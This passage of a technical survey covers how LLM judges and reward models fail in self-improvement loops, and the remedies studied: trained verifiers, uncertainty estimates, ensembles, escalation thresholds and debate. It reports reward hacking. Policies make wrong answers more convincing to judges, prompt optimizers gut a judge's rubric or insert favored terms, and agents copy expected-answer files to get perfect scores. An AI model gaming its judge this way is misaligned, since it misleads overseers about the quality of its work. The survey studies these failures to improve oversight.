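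The factor can fall even if the judge doesn't change. Filtering removes the errors that the judge catches and leaves the rest. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same response, it accepts every error left after one round, and its TNR on the new policy is zero. Later rounds can remove only errors that the judge sometimes catches.

This fits Song and colleagues' finding that two ways of judging gave different results. When the score was the probability the model gave to the label "Correct", which is always the same for a given response, the gap nearly vanished after one round. When the model wrote out an evaluation, which varies between attempts, the gap took two or three rounds to close. Using probability scores also changed accuracy on individual questions much more in a single round, so stable verdicts may not be the only reason the gap closed faster.

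Training a model on the responses it rates highest also makes its responses more alike. Song and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. Over the rounds, this chance rose for small k, as it should when the average response improves, but fell for large k. It probably fell because the judge rejected some rare correct answers and the policy stopped producing them, so later rounds couldn't select them.

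Narrowing is easiest to see when the judge is just the policy's own confidence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a loop whose reward is the log-probability that the policy assigns to its response. Suppose the policy gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. If a round of training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, the first wrong answer rises to 66% and the right one falls to 24%. The loop amplifies the policy's most likely answer whether or not it is right, so the same process improves accuracy on problems where that answer is right.

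As a policy improves, it becomes a better judge only if it learns something that judging also requires. In the Self-Rewarding experiment, better instruction following seems to have helped the model apply a rubric. Saunders and colleagues found that larger pretrained models also criticize better, but those models have learned from more than answers they approved themselves. A policy that only learns to give its best existing answers more often has learned nothing that would help it recognize its remaining errors.

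### Approval that rises without accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, showed that such a loop can raise the judge's acceptance rate without raising accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems and judged its own answers without a reference, and DPO trained it to prefer the ones it accepted. When answering, the model had to use a short format with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

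The new errors also convinced judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one of three training runs, the one with the smallest increase for the panel of three. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter and cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. The judge's reward caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge didn't become more lenient.

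At the start, the judge's verdicts contained some information. By the filtering formula, about 28% of the answers it accepted would have been correct, compared with 21% of all answers. The loop still didn't improve accuracy, possibly because the judge mostly distinguished easy problems from hard ones, while DPO compares answers to the same problem. So a positive gap measured over a whole test set doesn't guarantee that training will improve anything.

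The judge was much better at solving the problems than the policy, so the policy had not outgrown it. With reasoning allowed and the policy's answer hidden, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the same problems. It could have caught nearly all of the errors but didn't use that ability when it saw a plausible answer. In a smaller test, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure. Making it write down its own answer before comparing reduced this to 1.2%.

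A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same one. If it works independently, the share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, about 7% here. Zhou then used this kind of judging as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same and it didn't learn to solve problems without reasoning.

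The setting was chosen to allow a lot of inflation. The judge's pass rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the policies could reason and got 76–88% right, the excess was only 9 to 13 points. The outcome also varied by chance, with inflation appearing in three of five runs that used Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge.

Having the judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem, as Krumdick and colleagues' experiments with self-written references would suggest. Zhou also had judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared how often they approved their pick with how often it passed hidden tests. An 8B judge's approval rate exceeded the pass rate by 38 percentage points, and writing its own solution first reduced that gap to 23. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, writing one first increased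 the gap from 59 points to 64.

### Learning to judge from reference solutions

A judge that can't solve the problem needs information from somewhere else. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) supply reference solutions during training. They found that when a model can't find the flaw in a wrong solution, it often can if it has a correct one to compare with. So they use two copies of the model. The teacher is given the problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution, while the student is given only the problem and the attempt. The student is trained to give the verdicts and feedback the teacher would give, and is also rewarded for correct verdicts. After training, it can judge solutions without references.

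The main use is a loop of revision, in which Qwen3-8B writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the generator tries again, up to 20 times. The test problems were ones that Qwen3-8B solved on fewer than 20% of its attempts ("hard") or never solved in 32 attempts ("hardest"). On science questions, an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B was useless as a verifier, while the trained one made a large difference:

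| System | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The comparison with the larger models favors the small one, which had many attempts and a verifier trained on the same kind of question. The gains were smaller in mathematics, where the trained verifier raised final accuracy on the hard problems from 20.6% to 27.4%. Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts helped much less, as did using GPT-5.2 to grade the verifier's feedback.

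The untrained verifier's scores kept rising with each revision while accuracy stalled. The generator's weights didn't change, so reward hacking doesn't require training. Revising an answer in response to a judge's objections can be enough to make it more acceptable to the judge without making it correct.

The trained verifier's explanations were useful apart from its verdicts. Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with correct ones and varied only the feedback. On hard mathematics problems, feedback from the untrained verifier added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2.

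They also trained the generator inside the loop. They started from a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning on known answers. This version was only slightly better than the original model at checking its own work, which is direct evidence that a policy can improve without a matching improvement in its judging. The generator then practiced revising its solutions using the verifier's feedback, while the reward still came from comparing the final answer with the known one. Its first-attempt accuracy without the verifier rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps gave no gain.

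Most of that improvement didn't depend on the better verifier. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the generator provided its own feedback. The trained verifier made a larger difference once revision was allowed, when final accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with the generator's own feedback.

A verifier smaller than the generator can also benefit from training. With the original Qwen3-8B as the generator, a trained 4B verifier brought accuracy on hard problems to 26.4%, close to the 27.4% with the 8B verifier. A trained 1.7B verifier did about as well as an untrained 8B one. The name "self-trained" can mislead, because the training requires problems with known solutions. The experiments cover one round with fairly small models, and they don't show what happens when no one can write the reference solution.

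### Asking people when reward and performance diverge

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, deal with tasks that have no single right answer. Their system, VeriFine, trains a driving model that looks at camera images, explains its reasoning and plans a path. Claude Opus 5 grades the driving model's responses against a rubric that covers, for example, whether the plan is safe and whether the reasoning mentions everything relevant in view. A separate, much smaller model learns to imitate these grades and acts as the judge, providing the reward and changing alongside the driving model.

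The system also keeps a fixed set of 2,134 driving situations with reasoning that experts have checked. A second judge, which doesn't change during the process, compares the policy's reasoning with the experts'. Every 150 training steps, VeriFine computes two quantities:

- the policy's average progress on the fixed set over the last four checks
- the absolute difference between the change in the judge's reward and the change in performance on the fixed set.

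Little progress, or a large difference, suggests that the judge has become the bottleneck. The system then asks people to score those of the newest policy's responses on which the judge seems uncertain or inconsistent. An AI agent proposes changes to the rubric, and the system keeps a change only if it brings the judge's scores closer to the people's without making them much worse on earlier cases. People can also revise their scores when the agent points out something they missed.

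The first version of the small judge had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores in ordinary driving situations, but only 0.07 in the difficult ones collected later. After the rubric was revised and the judge retrained, the correlation on the difficult situations was 0.74. The drop probably exaggerates how bad the judge had become in general, because the system selected cases that were hard for the judge. The later situations were also different, such as pedestrians stepping into the lane, so the drop doesn't show that the policy had become more capable than its judge.

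The driving model scored 60.6 out of 100 before training. Zhou, Luo and colleagues trained a new policy with each version of the judge, always from the same starting model and for the same number of steps:

| Judge providing the reward | Score, training examples chosen at random | Score, training examples chosen using the judge |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second version | 65.3 | 70.6 |
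| Third version | 68.5 | 71.6 |

With random examples, training with the first judge left the policy worse than no training. The two revisions raised the result by almost ten points on the same training budget, so longer training can't explain the gain. The rubric revisions in the first two rounds used only 612 situations scored by people.

The scores come from the second judge, which learned from grades that several LLMs gave using a similar rubric. A policy trained to satisfy one rubric may therefore score well on the other for reasons that people wouldn't endorse. The average error in the planned paths hardly changed, falling from 2.14 meters to 2.12. Because every policy started afresh, the experiment doesn't test whether the judge could keep up with one policy that kept improving over many rounds.

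### Checks that can overrule the judge

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes loops that improve prompts instead of model weights. One LLM rewrites the instructions for a task, such as finding problems in contracts, and the loop keeps the new version if its score rises. Although this is a mild form of self-improvement, the loops still produced instructions that raised the score without improving the work.

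One loop was meant to improve a judge that rated computer code from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. Because the human ratings were closer to 3 on average than the judge's had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the placeholder. In another case, the optimizer instructed the model to begin every explanation with terms the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80%, but the model found problems no more accurately than before.

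Wahi responded by letting simple programmed checks overrule the LLM that reviews each proposed change. The checks limit how many instructions and examples a change can add, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and test whether the new prompt still produces output in the right format. If a change fails any of these checks, the reviewer can't approve it. If it passes and the reviewer approves, the system reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate drops.

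In about 50 rounds, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of those changes had passed the programmed checks and been approved by the reviewer before the tests showed that they made things worse. One cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer read only the proposed text, which doesn't show how a prompt will behave.

Another safeguard came from an accident. Some agents had access to files containing the expected answers, copied them, and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract questions. Agents with the same instructions but no file access scored 68%. A faulty question exposed the copying, because no honest analysis would produce its expected answer. Wahi now adds impossible questions on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

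The evidence for this design is thin. All the models came from one family, each result is from a single run, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. The experiments also had no parallel set of runs without the safeguards. The final rerun still relies on an LLM judge wherever the answers are free text, so a change that raises that judge's scores without improving the answers, like the preamble of favorite terms, could pass every check.

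## Detecting when a judge's verdict is unreliable

In VeriFine, people score the responses on which the judge seems uncertain. Other systems similarly use a judge's uncertainty to decide which verdicts to trust and which to pass to a person or a stronger model. This works only if the judge is less certain of the verdicts it gets wrong.

Sometimes a judge is wrong because it was trained on too little data like the response it is scoring. Researchers call this *epistemic* uncertainty, and it probably explains much of the disagreement among the 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained. A second model can expose this kind of error, and more data can fix it. More data can't remove *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from inconsistent labels, for example when people disagree about which response is better.

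A judge can also be confident and wrong. GPT-4o's solution left out the possibility that both primes could be 2, and the judge repeated the false claim in its own explanation. A judge that accepts a false step may be as confident in its verdict as it would be on a correct solution, in which case its confidence doesn't reveal the error.

### Calibration is not enough

A judge is calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups verdicts by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 65%, of which 60 are right. The differences are 20 and 5 points, so the ECE is 12.5 points.

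A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. If a strong generator is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts every answer with 90% confidence, the judge is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Finding errors depends on whether right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a random right verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the judge that accepts every answer, and 1 if confidence separates right from wrong perfectly.

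Developers often correct overconfidence with a fitted rule that, for example, turns every 95% into 75%. A rule that keeps verdicts in the same order of confidence can lower the ECE but can't raise the AUROC. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), order-preserving corrections to quality scores likewise brought them closer to the true values overall but didn't improve the choice between responses.

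### Asking the judge how sure it is

There are three common ways to get a confidence from a prompted judge:

- *Verdict probability* compares the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next word. If the model's raw scores for them are 3 and 1, its confidence in A is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%.
- *Stated confidence* is a number that the judge writes next to its verdict.
- *Repeated sampling* runs the judge several times with some randomness and takes the share of runs that agree with the majority.

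Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested all three confidence measures on JudgeBench's pairs of right and wrong responses. GPT-4o was right on about half of the pairs, and its ECE was 39 points with stated confidence, 45 with verdict probability and 47 with ten repeated samples. Across 14 judges, the ECE of stated confidence ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B, the most accurate, to 74 for Mistral-Nemo, the least accurate. Weak judges were generally the most overconfident.

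The largest of these errors may be exaggerated. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of the pairs, while random guessing should give 50%. The scoring, like JudgeBench's own, may have counted a verdict as wrong if it changed when the responses were swapped, whereas a judge's confidence applies to one order at a time.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, proposed another measure, called Simulated Annotators. The judge sees a few preferences from one human annotator and predicts that annotator's choice on a new pair. It repeats this with examples from other annotators, and the average of the predicted probabilities is its confidence. These are the results on AlpacaEval, a set of general chat responses with human preferences:

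| Judge | Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Verdict probability | 21.7 points | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Stated confidence | 21.5 points | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Simulated Annotators | 9.5 points | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | Verdict probability | 37.4 points | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | Stated confidence | 41.4 points | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | Simulated Annotators | 7.5 points | 0.63 |

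Neither of the usual confidence measures was higher for Mistral 7B's right verdicts than for its wrong ones. Simulated Annotators removed most of the model's calibration error but raised its AUROC only to 0.63, so a randomly chosen wrong verdict still had higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one more than a third of the time.

Simulated Annotators is also better suited to differences of taste than to errors of fact. People agreed with each other less on the pairs that the judges declined to decide (81.5%) than on the pairs they decided (90.2%), so the method picks out pairs that people find debatable. But the simulated annotators are all the same model, so if that model overlooks a missing case in a proof, they will probably all overlook it.

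A judge can also state its confidence at each step of its reasoning. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) multiplies these numbers and sends verdicts with a low product to a person. Longer reasoning lowers the product even when the confidence per step stays the same. Three steps at 90% give 73%, and seven give 48%. The method can also miss a coherent mistake, because the judge may report high confidence at every step.

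### Reading scores from inside the model

A judge's written rating leaves out some of the information in the model. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judges rated each response ten times. Even the most stable judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time. Ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, a 70B Llama model gave the better and worse response the same rating in more than 40% of pairs.

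Girrbach and colleagues therefore tried three scores that need no sampling. The first is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives 60% to a rating of 8 and 40% to a 9, the score is 8.4, whereas taking only the most probable rating would give 8. The second is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The third comes from a *linear probe*, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations.

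The first two methods raised average accuracy on pairwise benchmarks by up to 5 points over written ratings. The probability of "yes" was usually close to 0 or 1, so it was a poor guide to how good a response was. Probes helped most where the output probabilities were unreliable, and they can also estimate confidence directly. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that probes were substantially better calibrated than stated confidence or repeated sampling and used about a tenth of the computation.

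A probe is itself a judge trained on labeled examples, and a new generator can make those examples out of date. Although a probe can detect unexpressed doubt that the model represents internally, it can't detect a flawed solution that the model represents exactly as it would a correct one.

### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

If a judge's choice flips when the two responses swap places, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong unless the responses are equally good. A flip is therefore a good reason to distrust a verdict, and checking for one takes only one extra run. A verdict that doesn't flip is much weaker evidence that the judge is right.

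In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in 2026. They measured *test–retest reliability*, which is how well a judge agrees with itself when it grades the same items again. Qwen3 8B had the highest, at 0.992. But it also had the largest position bias of any judge on MT-Bench, where the share of its verdicts favoring the first response was 19 points away from 50%. Its chance-corrected accuracy on JudgeBench was the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

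The reliability is high partly because Norman and colleagues ran the judges at temperature 0, where a model nearly always writes its most probable word. Even a poor judge will mostly repeat itself at that setting, and one that always picked the first response would get a perfect reliability score.

The median position-flip rate of 16 judges rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both strong judges, flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

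Discarding verdicts that flip when the two responses are shown in the opposite order can still leave many errors. Llama 3.3 70B was right on 66.4% of JudgeBench pairs and flipped on 25.3%. Each flipped pair has one right verdict and one wrong one, so if both figures describe the same pairs, Llama was right in both orders on about 54% of pairs and wrong in both on about 21%. Keeping only the consistent verdicts would raise its accuracy to about 72%.

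Norman and colleagues left calibration for later work because most of the providers don't reveal the probabilities behind a verdict. An outside user therefore can't compute verdict probability for many current judges.

### Near the training data and far from it

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward model a built-in confidence by turning the difference between two scores into a probability. LeVine and colleagues tested whether this confidence falls when the responses become unfamiliar. Their reward model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.5 points on English summaries like those in its training data. The ECE rose to 20.0 points on the machine-translated summaries, where accuracy was almost 7 points lower. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence fell by only about one point.

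On summaries with a few random word changes, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With many changes, its confidence fell too, and its calibration became better than it had been on the original summaries. The reward model was therefore most overconfident near its training data. Its good calibration far from that data is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge can be well calibrated on near-gibberish just by giving every pair a confidence close to 50%.

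Outputs from a slightly stronger generator are probably similar to those the judge learned from. They are in the same language, about the same subjects and in much the same layout, so little in the text would lower the judge's confidence. But more of the stronger generator's mistakes are coherent, and judges tend to miss coherent mistakes. This is an inference from an experiment with an older, small reward model, in which the generator never changed.

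There seems to be no direct test of how a judge's confidence changes as the generator gets stronger. Zhou and colleagues came close by comparing wrong responses from weak and strong generators to the same problems, but their results cover only verdicts. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies whether a correction to a judge's confidence carries over from one task to another, but keeps the responses fixed. Adding verdict probabilities to Zhou and colleagues' design would help show whether judges accept strong generators' errors with less confidence than they accept correct answers. If they do, a developer can catch many of those errors by escalating doubtful verdicts. If the confidence is the same, no confidence threshold will separate the errors from the correct answers.

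LeVine and colleagues also proposed a way to flag unfamiliar inputs without access to the training data. Their *energy score* for a pair with reward scores r₁ and r₂ is

energy = −ln(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

A high energy marks a pair as unfamiliar. For translated responses, energy had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning a random translated pair had a higher energy than a random English one 73% of the time. Detection improved as responses became more garbled, so it worked worst on the least garbled responses, where the reward model was most overconfident.

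The formula has another weakness for reinforcement learning. Reward scores of 1 and 0 give an energy of −1.3, and scores of 5 and 4 give −5.3. Training pushes the policy toward high scores, so its responses will look increasingly familiar by this measure, even if the training data contained nothing like them.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and treats their disagreement as doubt. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and

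average − λ · variance,

where λ controls how heavily disagreement counts against a response.

Suppose all five models give response A a 2, while response B gets 6, 2, 2, 1 and 1. B has the higher average, 2.4, but its lowest score is 1, and with λ = 0.5 its penalized score is 0.7. Both cautious rules therefore select A. If all five models had overrated B equally, none of the three rules would correct the error.

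Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and deliberately mislabeled 25% of the training pairs. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, gold scores did not fall under either cautious rule, and final scores were up to 75% higher than with single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

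Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used human preferences and compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues, while in the other they came from separate pretraining runs. In best-of-n selection on a summarization task, the summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with the pretraining ensemble.

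Even in the more diverse ensemble, the members mostly rewarded the same habits, so their disagreement gave little warning. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy on the ensemble's scores, about 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong. All the members had learned from the same preferences, and training the policy turned a slight tendency in those preferences into a strong one.

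Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles of reward models often underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. LeVine and colleagues found good calibration there, but they tested on text with random word changes, which tend to shrink the difference between two scores and with it the confidence. Training instead moves a policy in whatever direction raises its score, where the reward models can all be confidently wrong.

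Panels of prompted judges share errors too. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that two judges differing only in training seed had more strongly correlated errors (0.36–0.39) than different models did on average (0.24).

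### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Newer reward models output a range as well as a score. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four designs, two of them ensembles. It counts a comparison as confident if the ranges of the two responses don't overlap, so the dangerous cases are confident comparisons that rank the worse response higher.

One of the designs keeps the language model fixed and calculates uncertainty from how well the training comparisons cover a response. With z for the model's internal representation of the response,

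uncertainty = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = sum over training pairs of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ represent the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair, and λI is a small constant term. Suppose the representation has two features, and 100 training pairs differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. With λ = 1, a response with a value of 1 on only the first feature has an uncertainty of about 0.1. A response with a value of 1 on only the second has an uncertainty of 1, because the training pairs don't show how that feature affects preference.

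This measure accounts for unfamiliarity, much as Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity does, but it depends on what the network represents. If a proof with a missing case has almost the same representation as a complete one, it gets almost the same score and the same low uncertainty.

None of the four designs was best in every setting, and the choice of design mattered less than the choice of starting model. Designs that kept the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Gains from larger models tapered off, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more overconfident. They didn't use any of the designs to train a policy, so the results don't show whether the estimates stay reliable when a policy is optimized against them.

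*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards. In its tests, ensemble-based baselines gave about the same uncertainty in familiar and unfamiliar subject areas. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) recommends using uncertainty estimates to adjust the KL penalty, so that the policy stays closer to its starting point when the reward model's uncertainty is high. This is sensible if the uncertainty is high where the reward model makes errors, but if it is low there, the rule loosens the penalty when the rewards are wrong.

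### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues use the judge's confidence without requiring it to be calibrated. The judge decides only the pairs on which its confidence exceeds a threshold, which they set using human-labeled pairs.

For each possible threshold, count the n labeled pairs above it and the k pairs among them on which the judge disagrees with people. The observed rate k/n could be low by luck, so the method uses an upper limit. This is the highest true disagreement rate R that would still produce k or fewer disagreements with probability at least δ:

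P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

The search starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until the upper limit exceeds the rate the developer will tolerate. Here is an invented example with 500 labeled pairs, a tolerated disagreement rate of 20% and δ = 10%:

| Confidence threshold | Pairs above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 8 | 8% | 13% |
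| 0.90 | 200 | 22 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 48 | 16% | 19% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 76 | 19% | 22% |

The method sets the threshold at 0.80 because at 0.70 the true disagreement rate could be 20% or more, even though the observed rate is lower. The judge then decides about 60% of new pairs and escalates the rest. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 90% over the choice of labeled pairs, that the judge agrees with people on at least 80% of the pairs it decides.

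With several judges, each one passes the pairs it is unsure of to the next, stronger judge, and each has its own threshold. Jung and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena with Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, aiming for 85% agreement. The three judges decided 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer than a fifth of the verdicts. Accepting any verdict to which GPT-4 Turbo itself assigned a probability of at least 85% met the target in only 0.1% of the splits.

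Reinforcement learning can use similar routing without the guarantee. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for the pairs it is confident about and sends the rest to a strong LLM judge. On reward model benchmarks, this did significantly better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. However, pairs that the reward model judges incorrectly with high confidence never reach the strong judge.

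### How a new generator breaks the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the labeled pairs and the new pairs are *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing systematic distinguishes one set from the other. Labeled pairs from last year's generators don't meet this condition when the new pairs come from this year's generators.

In the example above, the judge agreed with people on 84% of the labeled pairs above the threshold. Suppose the worse response had a surface error in 75% of those pairs, where the judge was right 94% of the time, and a coherent mistake in the other 25%, where it was right 54% of the time. Overall agreement is then 0.75 × 94% + 0.25 × 54% = 84%. If a stronger generator reverses the proportions, agreement falls to 0.25 × 94% + 0.75 × 54% = 64%, below the promised 80%. The judge is still as accurate on each kind of mistake, and its confidence can look the same.

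Jung and colleagues tested their method on unfamiliar models by splitting the Chatbot Arena data so that no model appeared in both the calibration and the test pairs. The method still met its target in more than 90% of trials. At the 85% target, the share of pairs it decided fell from 63% to 55%. But the split was random, so the test models were on average no stronger than the calibration models. Calibrating on weak models and testing on strong ones would be much closer to the situation developers face.

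New labels on the new generator's responses restore the guarantee, but the method may have to escalate more of those responses. If the judge is as confident about coherent mistakes as about correct answers, there may be no threshold that passes, and the method will then escalate everything. In reinforcement learning, the policy also changes after every update, so the labels start to go out of date as soon as people supply them.

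When no stronger judge is available, the difficult cases go to people, whose confidence can be just as misleading. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which programmers checked model-written conditions that a program's output must satisfy. They were much better at recognizing correct conditions than at catching incorrect ones, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect conditions they caught and 97 on those they accepted, so they could accept a plausible mistake without hesitating.

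## Helping a weaker judge with critiques, debate and checks

When a judge's confidence doesn't reveal its mistakes and there is no reference answer, a stronger model could help by finding flaws in the answer being judged and reporting them to the judge.

Showing the judge a model's critiques could backfire, because a model that can find flaws can also invent them, and a judge that couldn't check the answer may not be able to check the critique either. A method like this is useful only if it leads the judge to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones.

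### A critic for the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a format called proposer–critic debate. The generator writes a solution, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, states whether it agrees and why. The two then argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides whether the solution is correct. The critic loses if it objects to a correct solution, which discourages it from objecting to everything.

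The main comparison is with *consultancy*, in which the generator defends its solution and no critic responds. Elasky and colleagues also tried giving the judge the solution alone, or the solution with only the critic's first assessment.

The experiments used 976 programming-contest problems, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce a new grid exactly. The judge sees the whole problem and solution. Its score is the macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognizing correct solutions and for recognizing wrong ones. A judge that accepts every solution gets an F1 score of zero for recognizing wrong ones.

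| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Generator's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Change in macro-F1, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points |
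| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could be due to chance. With simpler instructions, the judge in the larger Qwen pair did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points.

Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong solutions. The next table gives the wrong solutions each judge accepted, as a percentage of all solutions.

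| Judge | Solution alone | With the generator's defense | With the critic's first assessment | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.3% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0% | 27.7% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.3% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 14.9% |

Compared with consultancy, debate lowered false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 points for the first three judges. These figures are percentages of all solutions, most of which were correct, so the effect on the wrong ones is larger. Only about 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's programs were wrong, so the drop in false acceptances corresponds to a rise in its judge's TNR from roughly 39% to 67%.

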